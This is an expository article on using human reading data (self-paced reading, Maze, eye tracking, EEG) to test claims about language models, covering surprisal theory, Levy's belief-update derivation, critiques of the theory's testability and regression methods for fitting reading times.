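# Human reading data as a test of how language models process text

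## Reading records, language models and claims about their inner workings

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people produce and understand language, and much of its evidence comes from reading. As a person reads a sentence, an instrument records, word by word, how long the reading takes, where the eyes go, or the voltages on the scalp. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also take in text piece by piece, and after each piece they assign a probability to every possible next piece. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model gets from the text to those probabilities. Researchers in both fields study whether a model processes a sentence the way people do, which they test by comparing records of people reading with a number computed from the model.

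### Four ways to record a reader

Most people stumble on the sentence *When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm*, although it is grammatical. "Attacked" can be used with or without an object, and readers first take "the lamb" as its object. When they reach "remained", which needs a subject, they have to reinterpret "the lamb" as the start of a new clause. Psycholinguists use the term garden-path sentence for one whose beginning suggests a structure that a later word rules out. A comma after "attacked" prevents this misreading, so the version with the comma serves as the control. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on "remained" and the next few words when the comma is missing. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, take the pair from a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published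 in 2024, with reading times from 2,000 people.

Those 2,000 people did self-paced reading, the cheapest way to time a reader. The screen shows dashes in place of the words. Pressing the space bar uncovers "When", and the next press covers it and uncovers "the". The time between two presses counts as the reading time of the word on view. Readers can't look back, but the dashes show them how much of the sentence is left. People can take part from home, which makes large samples possible. However, Boyce and Levy (2023), in *A-maze of Natural Stories*, rate the method as noisier than eye tracking and more prone to spillover, the effect of one word's difficulty on the reading time of the words after it. A reader who has trouble at "remained" may not slow down until "relatively". Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, point out that the largest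 garden-path effects in the benchmark data fall one word late.

The Maze task makes reading less natural in order to locate processing difficulty more precisely. At each step the reader sees two words and has to pick the only one that can continue the sentence. After "When the girl attacked the lamb", the choice might be between "remained" and "theirs". To pick with confidence, the reader must already have fitted "remained" into the sentence, so any difficulty with the word should slow that choice. Finding all the wrong words by hand is tedious, so since 2020 researchers have used language models to search for words with a very low probability in the context, in a version called A-maze.

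Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, ran both tasks on sentences built like the one about the lamb. The slowdown on the word after the disambiguating word was nearly four fifths as large as the slowdown on the disambiguating word in self-paced reading, and about a fifth as large in the Maze. The comparison is rough, because the Maze figure for the disambiguating word also covers some sentences that end on it. Nobody reads the way the Maze requires outside an experiment, but Boyce and Levy find that people can follow thousand-word stories in the Maze and answer questions about them afterwards.

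Eye tracking comes closest to ordinary reading. The whole sentence is on the screen, and a camera follows the eyes as they rest on one spot (a fixation), jump to another (a saccade) and often jump backwards (a regression). In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled the right eye a thousand times a second and analysed the records of 368 people.

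An invented example shows how researchers derive measurements from eye-movement records. Suppose a reader looks at "remained" for 220 milliseconds, shifts to another point in the word for 90, goes back to "attacked" for 250 and then to "lamb" for 180, returns to "remained" for 200, and then moves on to "relatively".

| Measure | What it counts | Value for "remained" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 220 ms |
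| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 310 ms |
| Regression out | Whether the eyes first leave the word to the left | Yes |
| Go-past time | Everything from the first fixation on the word until the eyes move to its right, rereading included | 940 ms |

Papers use different names for the same reading measures. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026), for example, uses "first-pass time" for gaze duration and "regression-path duration" for go-past time.

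Gaze duration and go-past time differ by a factor of three here, for one visit to one word, so a claim that a model "fits eye movements" means little unless we know which measure it fits. The early measures depend strongly on how common and how expected a word is. Models of eye movements treat regressions as a sign that the reader failed to fit the word into what came before. Timkey and Huang's group therefore split their trials by the direction in which the eyes first leave the word, and computed reading times separately for each direction. None of the measures in the table includes time spent on words further right, which matters for any comparison with a language model. The method also has limitations. Readers often skip short words such as "the", difficulty with one word still affects reading times on later words, and the equipment is expensive and restricts the work to a laboratory.

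Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at electrodes on the scalp. Other brain activity obscures the response to a single word, so researchers average the signal that follows a word's appearance over many trials. The result is called an event-related potential. Blinks and eye movements distort the signal, so the words usually appear one at a time in the middle of the screen. In the experiment behind *Strong Prediction*, a study of the N400 and language models, each word appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 200 milliseconds. Readers cannot control the pace or return to earlier words, so they cannot reread "attacked" even if they need to after reaching "remained".

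Two of these potentials matter most for language. The N400 is a negative swing that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for less likely words. The last word of "the lamb remained relatively *rectangular*" should produce a large one. The P600 is a positive swing that peaks near 600 milliseconds. Researchers associate it with syntax, specifically with detecting an error or with the effort of integrating a word, and would look for it at a word like "remained". These interpretations of the two potentials are less certain than the measured voltages.

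Much of the research uses ordinary prose instead of trick sentences. Natural Stories, a set of ten stories totalling about 10,000 words, has self-paced reading times from 181 people. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) also uses Maze reading times for these stories from 95 people. OneStop has eye-movement data from 180 people across 30 articles. EEG datasets tend to be smaller. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, for example, uses data from 24 people who read 205 sentences from novels.

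### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, rather than as words. A common word is usually one token, while rarer words and contractions are split into several. For example, GPT-2, a 2019 model that reading researchers still use widely, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", as Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*.

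Most current models, including GPT-2, are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its state, and passes the states through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers per state. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from the states at earlier positions, and then a small network processes the result. Each of the two adds its output to the state. By the middle of the stack, the state at "lamb" can also hold information about "girl" and "attacked". After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation and converts the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

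A forward pass has no equivalent of a regression. The states at "the", "girl" and "attacked" each depend only on that token and the ones before it, so "remained" cannot change them, although the computation at "remained" can use them again. Every token also goes through the same number of layers, however hard a person would find it, so timing the computer would reveal almost nothing about difficulty. This is one reason researchers use the model's probabilities instead.

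### Surprisal

The usual way to express those probabilities is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. If a model gives "remained" a probability of 1/8 when the comma is there and 1/1024 when it is missing (made-up figures), the surprisals are 3 bits and 10 bits, because 8 is 2 to the third power and 1024 is 2 to the tenth. Halving the probability adds one bit. A word that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal has no upper limit.

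If a word consists of several tokens, their surprisals add up, so a first token with probability 1/4 and a second with 1/8 give 2 + 3 = 5 bits. But researchers differ in how they decide where a word ends and what to do with commas and apostrophes. Kiegeland and colleagues want researchers to fix their unit of analysis first and then convert the model's probabilities to it, because token boundaries are a by-product of text compression and shouldn't be treated as a theory of words.

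The idea that surprisal affects reading is older than the language models now used to calculate it. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that the time a person takes to read a word is proportional to its surprisal. The worked example was the well-known garden-path sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell", in which "raced past the barn" turns out to describe the horse. Using a small grammar with probabilities from a sample of newspaper text, Hale calculated at most 1 bit for each of the first six words and about 5.9 bits for "fell", the word where people get stuck. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same formula by assuming that the effort lies in revising one's beliefs about the sentence. Together these proposals make up surprisal theory, which in its strong form explains every source of reading difficulty,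 from rare words to misleading structure, by surprisal alone.

Surprisal tracks reading times in ordinary prose but predicts much less slowing than garden-path sentences cause. Wagers and Dillon (2025), in *Sentence Processing*, describe the rival account, in which the reader settles on a main analysis, discovers at a later word such as "remained" that it was wrong, and has to repair it. They also allow that both accounts might be true at different levels of description, with surprisal describing what readers compute and reanalysis describing how they compute it.

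### Three kinds of claim about a model

People who say that a model "understands" the lamb sentence as readers do could mean quite different things. The simplest claim is that the model gives "remained" a much lower probability without the comma than with it. This is a claim about output, and one can check it by running both versions and comparing the probabilities. Surprisal is also a measure of output, so one can obtain it without looking inside the model.

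Other claims concern what researchers can decode from a model's inner states. One such claim might be that the state at "lamb" carries the information that the lamb is the object of "attacked". The standard test is to collect such states from many sentences of known structure, train a small classifier (a probe) to tell objects from subjects, and try it on new sentences. *SIGNAL*, a collection of EEG recordings, includes a similar test. Its 600 sentences come in sets of four, with one correct sentence, one with an error of meaning, one with an error of grammar and one with both. *SIGNAL* tests whether the intermediate states of language models distinguish these four types. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the states, but the model may never use it.

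The claim that the model gives "remained" a low probability *because* it has parsed the lamb as the object is causal. To test it, one would change the part of the state that seems to carry the object reading, leave everything else alone, and run the remaining layers. If the claim is right, "remained" should become more likely. This is hard to do cleanly in a model like GPT-2, which stores no explicit parse to edit. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which build an explicit parse and predict the next word from it. They could set the number of parses the model keeps at once, from 1 to 1,000, and see how the surprisals changed. Their results apply to this kind of model, and a transformer may work differently.

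One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model might assign 10 bits to "remained" without representing objects at all, because a verb rarely follows "attacked the lamb" in its training text. Or a probe might find the object reading in the model's state at "lamb", but erasing that reading might leave the 10 bits unchanged.

A language model's output can be compared with human reading because surprisal theory turns a word's probability into a predicted reading time. The same theory makes claims about the model's inner workings harder to test. Levy calls surprisal a causal bottleneck, meaning that two models that assign the same probabilities to words predict the same difficulty, however differently they represent the sentence. If this is right, reading times cannot distinguish between the two models. But some measures may depend on structure in a way that word probability misses,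 and the difficulty of garden-path sentences gives some reason to think so. In that case, a regressive eye movement or a P600 might correspond to something inside the model. Could reading data then count for or against a claim about what a middle layer holds, or about why a transformer assigns "remained" a surprisal of 10 bits?

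## Turning a claim about a model into a prediction about readers

Reading data can count against a claim about a model only with a further assumption, because a model contains probabilities and long lists of numbers, not reading times. This assumption, called a linking hypothesis, connects a quantity in the model to a quantity that researchers measure in people. The most common one comes from surprisal theory, which says that each extra bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds (an invented figure), readers should spend 28 milliseconds longer on "remained" in the version without the comma, where the word has 7 extra bits of surprisal.

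Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* that a word's surprisal can affect readers only once they have met the word. Studies that explain reading times by surprisal, length and frequency therefore assume that readers decide how long to spend on a word after identifying it. That assumption would be wrong for readers who decide beforehand, based on a guess about what is coming.

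### Three levels of description

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing a system, and much of the argument about surprisal depends on the distinction between them. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil are the same at the computational level because both add numbers. They differ at the other two levels because the calculator works on binary digits with transistors, while the child works on decimal digits with a brain.

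Surprisal theory belongs to the computational level. It describes the problem of updating beliefs about a sentence as the words arrive, and it predicts how difficult each update will be, but it does not specify how the reader performs the update. A claim that a transformer's middle layer represents "the lamb" as the object of "attacked" is algorithmic. The distinction matters when someone calls a model's processing humanlike. They must mean that it is humanlike at one of these two levels, since brains and computer chips have little in common physically.

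### From belief updates to surprisal

Partway through a sentence, a reader does not know how it will end. Levy represents the reader's state as a probability distribution over complete structures, where a structure is a whole sentence together with its analysis. Each new word changes the distribution. Levy's single stipulation is that the difficulty of the word is proportional to the size of the change, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures it. To compute the divergence, one takes the ratio of each structure's probability after the word to its probability before, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the probabilities after the word:

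$$D(P_{\text{after}} \,\|\, P_{\text{before}}) = \sum_T P_{\text{after}}(T) \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{after}}(T)}{P_{\text{before}}(T)}$$

If the word changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero.

Suppose a reader has reached "When the girl attacked the lamb", and only two of the structures under consideration continue with "remained". In one, the lamb remained calm, with a probability of 3/256. In the other, it remained in the field, with a probability of 1/256. Together they have a probability of 4/256, or 1/64. When "remained" appears, every other structure drops to zero because it has a different word in that position. The word fits the two remaining structures equally well, so they keep their ratio of three to one and their probabilities rise to 3/4 and 1/4. Each probability has grown by a factor of 64, whose base-2 logarithm is 6. The divergence is the weighted average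 of these two logarithms, so it is 6 bits, which is also the surprisal of a word with a probability of 1/64.

The general proof follows the same steps. Before the new word, the probability of a structure that fits the text so far is its original probability $P(T)$ divided by the probability of the words already read. Afterwards it is $P(T)$ divided by the probability of those words plus the new one. In the ratio of the two, $P(T)$ cancels:

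$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(T)}{P_{\text{before}}(T)} = \frac{P(w_1 \dots w_k)}{P(w_1 \dots w_{k+1})} = \frac{1}{P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_k)}$$

This is the same number for every surviving structure, and the survivors' probabilities sum to 1, so

$$D(P_{\text{after}} \,\|\, P_{\text{before}}) = -\log_2 P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_k)$$

The proof assumes that the reader considers every possible structure, and Levy grants that the equality is only approximate when the set is limited. It also assumes that what the reader knows from outside the sentence doesn't change at the same moment. The stipulation about difficulty is separate from the mathematics. A reviewer objected that a large change in a probability need not take more work than a small one. Levy replied that the brain plausibly stores such probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes use more resources. That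 is a reasonable guess about brains, but the proof doesn't depend on it and can't be used as evidence for it.

Another condition is that a structure must fix its words exactly. Vigly's *The Cost of Information* gives an example in which it doesn't. Someone reads "I want to visit England because I love the quaint English", followed by the misspelled "langauge". Suppose the reader expected "countryside" with a probability of 3/4 and "language" with 1/4, and a writer who means "language" produces this typo one time in eight. The string "langauge" then has a probability of 1/32, or 5 bits of surprisal. But the reader's belief that the writer means "language" rises from 1/4 to 1, an update of 2 bits. The other 3 bits concern only the spelling.

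Vigly tested this with self-paced reading, using expected and unexpected words with and without typos. Language models gave high surprisals to all the misspelled words. People slowed down relatively little for a typo in an expected word, and much more when the word was also unexpected. So, at least for typos, surprisal differs from the size of the belief update, and reading times follow the belief update.

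### The bottleneck, and ways around it

Since $P(T)$ cancels, the structures affect the predicted difficulty only through the probability of the next word. This is the reason for Levy's causal bottleneck. One model might keep an explicit list of parses while another has only learned which words tend to follow which. If both give "remained" a probability of 1/64, they predict the same slowdown at that word.

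Levy applied the argument to McDonald and Shillcock's finding that the probability of a word given only the word before it helps to predict reading times in newspaper text. A reader with a full grammar would show the same correlation, because their expectations would also depend partly on the previous word, so the finding does not show that readers keep a tally of word pairs. The bottleneck has a limit, because models that agree on one word seldom agree on every word of every sentence. When models with different inner workings produce different probabilities, reading times can provide evidence for one model over another.

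Researchers need a different link if they want reading data to bear more directly on a model's inner workings. Zhou and colleagues measure how much a word changes the reader's beliefs about the syntactic tree alone, ignoring the identity of the words. By this measure, "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" can have similar updates at the last word, although "table" is far more surprising. In preliminary tests, one standard way of drawing dependency trees often gave results that did not match the human pattern, and the researchers adopted a closely related one. This link makes claims about structure testable, but the choice of tree affects the results and gives researchers another setting to adjust.

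Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, links reading times to extrapolation error, which is how far a model's hidden state at a word departs from the path the earlier states were following. In the Natural Stories data, extrapolation error had almost no correlation with surprisal (0.044). Surprising words that stayed on the path took about 4% longer to read than words low on both measures, and unsurprising words that left the path took about 0.8% longer. If surprisal were a strict bottleneck and the model's surprisals matched the reader's, the 0.8% effect should not exist. However, the effect is small, and the model's surprisals only estimate the reader's, so the hidden states may reflect some predictability that the estimate missed.

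### What a mismatch can refute

Suppose someone claims that GPT-2 treats "the lamb" as the object of "attacked" until it reaches "remained". This predicts something about readers only if we also assume that people read the sentence the same way and that giving up the object reading slows them down. If readers didn't slow down at "remained", at least one of the three statements would be false, but the claim about GPT-2 could still be true. Similarly, data on how children do sums could refute the claim that a calculator adds the way children do, but not the claim that it works in binary.

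Human data bear differently on claims about output, inner states and causes. Given a link such as surprisal theory, researchers can test fairly directly whether a model's *output* resembles human expectations. The claim that a probe can *decode* the object reading from the state at "lamb" depends on the probe's results. Reading data become relevant only if the claim adds that readers hold the same analysis at the same word. Testing a claim about *causes* requires intervening on the model. Human experiments can then show whether the corresponding change, such as adding a comma, has the corresponding effect on people.

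A researcher can defend even the claim that a model is humanlike against a bad result by blaming the assumed link between surprisal and reading time. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for garden-path sentences, where standard models predict far too little slowing. The models' probabilities may differ from people's, or the difficulty of these sentences may not be a matter of surprisal at all. Reading times alone cannot decide between these explanations, so a researcher who wants to attribute the mismatch to the model needs separate evidence for the link, for example from other sentences or other models.

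A match supports less than people tend to assume, because every model with the same probabilities would have matched equally well.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem when they judge explanations of a model's behavior. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

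Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no special part in the model's decisions.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of explanations or use human answers as the standard. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human answers show what a model should do, but a faithful explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes.

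Reading records can be misused in the same way. Suppose a diagram of GPT-2's attention at "remained" highlights "attacked", the word that readers' eyes often go back to. This resemblance doesn't show that the model is reconsidering the verb, because the eye movements are evidence about readers and would be the same whether or not the highlighted connection affected GPT-2's output. To find out whether it did, one would have to remove the connection and run the model again.

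Jacovi and Goldberg also found that many tests of faithfulness rest on a rarely stated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list this assumption without defending it. If it were true, matching predictions would be evidence about how the models work internally. The bottleneck argument does not support it. The field has not settled on a better test, either. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers still assess faithfulness through indirect measures, whose results can vary by task or model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

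### Is surprisal a theory?

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, tested what happens inside models with similar outputs. (They capitalize "Surprisal" when they mean the theory and not when they mean the number.) They compared GPT-2 with two models of similar size: Pythia, which also predicts the next word, and RoBERTa, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They used 3,085 sentence beginnings that people had completed. At the last layer, the probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92.

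The researchers then used the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's state into a next-word prediction, to follow those probabilities from layer to layer. In Pythia, the words that people had chosen gained probability gradually. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, much of the change came abruptly at the end. In a second experiment, the researchers counted how many of each layer's top ten guesses were real words. Pythia's early layers produced mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's guesses included many common words from the start. RoBERTa produced words in its first and last layers, but fragments and punctuation in the middle ones.

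They argue that surprisal, as researchers now use it, predicts reading times without explaining them. Hale's original proposal said what the reader represents (a grammar) and how the probabilities arise (a parser). Researchers now take probabilities from dozens of language models, treat the models as interchangeable and keep whichever fits best, on the grounds that surprisal is neutral about representations. But a computational-level theory is informative only if one understands the function well enough to say which of its properties would survive a change of algorithm, and nobody understands a large language model that well. A language model is also a poor algorithmic theory, because researchers seldom vary the algorithm to see what matters.

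In May 2025 the maintainers of Natural Stories announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were off by one word. More than 120 papers had cited the dataset, and many reported good fits. The main response was advice to rerun the analyses, but Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think researchers should also ask why surprisal had fit the data so well when the times were attached to the wrong words. Spillover may be part of the answer. Yoshida and colleagues, for instance, include the surprisals of the two preceding words in their analysis, and a regression of this kind can absorb some of the shift.

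The best reply to the main argument comes from another critic of surprisal theory, Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*. Cotterell objects that the argument would make every computational-level theory fail, because measuring anything at that level requires a particular algorithm. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues answer that they are criticizing only black boxes, but Cotterell finds no definition in their paper by which a transformer is a black box and a probabilistic grammar is not.

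The reply seems right about predictability. A computational-level theory allows different ways of computing the same probabilities, and one can use a model to measure predictability without knowing how it works. But the reply doesn't support inferring from a good fit that a model's layers work like a reader's mind. The experiments are strong evidence against that inference, and Levy's bottleneck argument leads to the same conclusion.

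### Can surprisal theory be wrong?

Cotterell's own criticism is that surprisal theory, as researchers now practise it, cannot fail. The theory holds that difficulty equals a constant times surprisal, plus a baseline that may depend on the context, under *some* language model. It doesn't specify which one. Cotterell shows that for practically any pattern of difficulty one can construct a model that fits perfectly. Let $d(w)$ be the difficulty of word $w$ in a given context, and define

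$$q(w) = \frac{2^{-d(w)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{w'} 2^{-d(w')}$$

Taking the negative base-2 logarithm gives a surprisal, in bits, of $d(w) + \log_2 Z$, which is the difficulty plus a term that is the same for every word in that context. Cotterell uses natural logarithms instead.

If three possible next words, "bleated", "slept" and "remained", have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, raising two to the negative of each difficulty gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which sum to 7/8. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or surprisals of about 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. Each difficulty is exactly its word's surprisal plus the same constant, about 0.19. If the difficulties are reversed, so that "bleated" is hardest and "remained" easiest, the same method yields another model that fits just as well. The one technical condition is that the difficulty of ending a sentence must not grow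 too fast as the sentence gets longer, and real reading times appear to meet it.

Cotterell compares this with the slogan "survival of the fittest". If fitness means leaving many offspring, the slogan means only that organisms that leave many offspring leave many offspring. Biologists and philosophers avoided this circularity by basing fitness on the organism's body and environment, which they can study without counting its offspring. Surprisal theory needs a similar way to choose the language model without looking at reading times.

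Cotterell argues that for two decades researchers assumed, without saying so, that the right model was the one that best captured a corpus of text. This made the theory testable, because models that predict text better should then also predict reading times better. Recent findings that the largest models fit reading times worse have undermined the assumption. Defining the right model as the one in the reader's head doesn't make the theory testable, because without independent evidence about that model, researchers can still choose it to match the data.

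Yoshida and colleagues came close to carrying out the construction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on reading times for garden-path sentences and tested it on sentences it had not seen. Before fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the human slowdown one word after the disambiguating word, depending on the type of sentence. After fine-tuning, it predicted 73% to 83%, and it also fitted ordinary prose better. They conclude that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute in practice if researchers can train the model however they like.

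A control experiment in the same study gives reason for caution about that conclusion. People find the verb harder in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", probably because of the demands on memory. When the researchers adjusted GPT-2 on this contrast, leaving out the spillover terms, the best version produced only 22% of the human effect, and in most cases the adjustment made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary reading times. Training in practice doesn't produce every model that the formula permits, though larger or more varied training data might produce more of them.

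Defenders also reply, more generally, that no theory can be tested against data on its own. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration would also predict nothing if one could choose the force to suit each motion. It makes predictions only when combined with separate laws of force, such as gravitation. Cotterell accepts the comparison and asks defenders for their equivalent of gravitation. One candidate is lossy-context surprisal, in which the model works from an imperfect memory of the sentence, and evidence other than reading data determines how that memory degrades. Another reply is that people predict as well as their limited resources allow. Cotterell welcomes this too, provided its supporters specify the limits in advance.

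The tautology is less of a problem for tests of a particular model. If the claim is about GPT-2 as released, the model's probabilities are already fixed, and the only free parameter in Levy's version of the theory is how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. The claim can therefore be wrong, and it fails on garden-path sentences. The test becomes circular again when researchers respond to that failure by adjusting the model to fit the same kind of reading times, or by trying fifty models and reporting the best-fitting one as humanlike.

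### What a claim has to specify

Before anyone can test a claim about a model against human data, it should specify:

1. The exact model, including its size and training, chosen without looking at the reading data it has to predict.
2. The quantity in the model and the place to measure it, such as the surprisal of "remained" or the state at "lamb" in layer 6.
3. Whether the claim is about the model only or also about people, and at which of Marr's levels the two should agree.
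4. The human measure, the direction and shape of the link, and whether the effect should fall on the word itself or on the next one.
5. What simpler explanations predict, starting with word length and frequency and, for claims about inner states, surprisal.
6. The result that would make its author give it up.

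## Measuring how well surprisal predicts reading times

To test surprisal on ordinary prose, researchers take a text for which they have reading times, compute the surprisal of each word, and check whether the surprisals help predict the times. Surprising words also tend to be long and rare, and people read such words slowly in any context, so a simple correlation between surprisal and reading time is not enough.

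### The regression

Researchers separate these influences with a regression, a formula that predicts a reading time by adding up the effects of several properties of the word. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used a typical one. Written out, it predicts the reading time $y_t$ of the word at position $t$ as

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{2}\left(\beta^{\text{len}}_k\,\ell_{t-k} + \beta^{\text{freq}}_k\,f_{t-k} + \beta^{\text{sur}}_k\,s_{t-k}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

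Here $\ell$ is a word's length in characters and $s$ is its surprisal. The rarity $f$, also called unigram surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the word's frequency in the language as a whole. The sum covers the word and the two before it, so the regression can capture spillover. The error term $\varepsilon$ is the part of the reading time that the formula doesn't explain. Fitting the regression means finding the coefficients $\beta$ that bring the formula closest to the recorded times. The coefficient $\beta^{\text{sur}}_0$ is then the number of extra milliseconds for each bit of surprisal.

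The table works through an invented example for "remained" in the sentence without the comma. It leaves out the length and rarity of the earlier words.

| Part of the prediction | Value | Effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 150 ms |
| Length of "remained" | 8 letters | 5 ms per letter | 40 ms |
| Rarity of "remained" | 14 bits | 2 ms per bit | 28 ms |
| Surprisal of "remained" | 10 bits | 4 ms per bit | 40 ms |
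| Surprisal of "lamb" | 6 bits | 1 ms per bit | 6 ms |
| Predicted reading time | | | 264 ms |

With the comma, "remained" has a surprisal of 3 bits, which contributes 12 milliseconds instead of 40, so its predicted reading time falls to 236 milliseconds. The prediction for "relatively" also falls, by 7 milliseconds, because the word before it is 7 bits less surprising.

### The log-likelihood gain

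To test whether surprisal helps predict reading times, researchers fit two regressions. The baseline contains only word length and rarity, and the other adds surprisal. They then compare the two on data not used to fit them, because extra terms never worsen the fit to the original data, even if the terms are useless.

A regression predicts a whole distribution of reading times, usually a bell curve around its best guess. The likelihood of a recorded time is the height of the curve at that point. The log-likelihood gain is the average difference between the two regressions over $N$ held-out words:

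$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[\log p_{\text{with}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{without}}(y_t)\Big]$$

Suppose that both bell curves have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds and that the reader spent 280 milliseconds on "remained". The penalty for each regression is then the square of its error divided by $2 \times 40^2$. If the baseline predicted 240 milliseconds, its penalty is 0.5. The regression with surprisal predicted 264, so its penalty is 0.08, and the gain on this word is 0.42 in natural logarithms. On another word, surprisal might push the prediction from 10 to 20 milliseconds off, which would raise the penalty by about 0.09. Average gains in real data are much smaller than 0.42 because gains and losses on individual words largely cancel out.

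Wilcox and colleagues divide the data into ten parts and test on each part after fitting to the other nine. A permutation test then estimates how often a gain of that size would arise if surprisal made no difference.

### Evidence from ordinary reading

In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) combined eye-tracking data from newspaper articles with self-paced reading of short passages. They estimated word probabilities with a model that counts short sequences of words. Reading time rose in proportion to surprisal, from almost certain words to words with a probability of one in a million. Wilcox and colleagues give the slope as 3.75 milliseconds per bit.

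Wilcox and colleagues tested whether this held outside English, using twelve Wikipedia-style articles from the MECO corpus. The eleven languages they studied included Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. Translators had produced versions with the same content in every language, and 29 to 54 native speakers read each version. With surprisals from the multilingual model mGPT, the gain for gaze duration was significantly above zero in every language and ranged from 0.012 to 0.040. Each bit of a word's surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to its gaze duration, and each bit of the previous word's surprisal added up to 2 more. Surprisal two words back had no obvious effect. Results for first fixations were less consistent.

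The gains were larger in Italian and Russian than in Spanish and Hebrew, even with surprisals from models trained on equal amounts of text. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, which appears even between Spanish and Italian, two closely related languages.

They also tested whether readers partly decide in advance how long to spend on a word. For this they used contextual entropy, which is the surprisal a reader should expect on average before seeing the next word. Replacing surprisal with entropy usually made the predictions worse, but adding entropy to surprisal improved them slightly across the languages as a whole. Readers thus seem to respond mainly to the word itself and to adjust their reading time slightly in advance.

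Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) put together the largest collection of English data in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. The collection has six datasets with over 2.2 million observations.

| Dataset | Method | Readers | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Self-paced reading | 35 | 136,907 |
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 178 | 1,013,377 |
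| Natural Stories | Maze | 95 | 97,527 |
| Dundee | Eye tracking | 10 | 408,439 |
| GECO | Eye tracking | 14 | 374,179 |
| Provo | Eye tracking | 84 | 213,224 |

Shain and colleagues used an analysis that allowed a word's effect to develop over real time instead of tying it to a fixed number of later words. They fitted it to half the data, used a quarter for tuning and kept the rest for the final test. Surprisals from all five language models they used, ranging from a table of word counts to GPT-3, improved predictions on the test data.

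Provo's reading times can also be compared with human guesses from a cloze task, in which people read the beginning of a text and write the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who write it. GPT-2's surprisals predicted Provo's reading times at least as well as cloze surprisals did, and significantly better for gaze duration and go-past time. One likely reason is that a cloze task cannot measure small probabilities. Smith and Levy put its practical limit at about 5% to 10%, and most words in a text are less probable than that.

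Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, found that surprisal helps predict reading times in Chinese. Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect, but one of them used small datasets and models trained mostly on other languages. Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained five models of different sizes on Chinese text, saved 40 versions of each during training, and tested them on three eye-tracking corpora with 167 readers altogether. Surprisal raised the log-likelihood for every version, corpus and measure.

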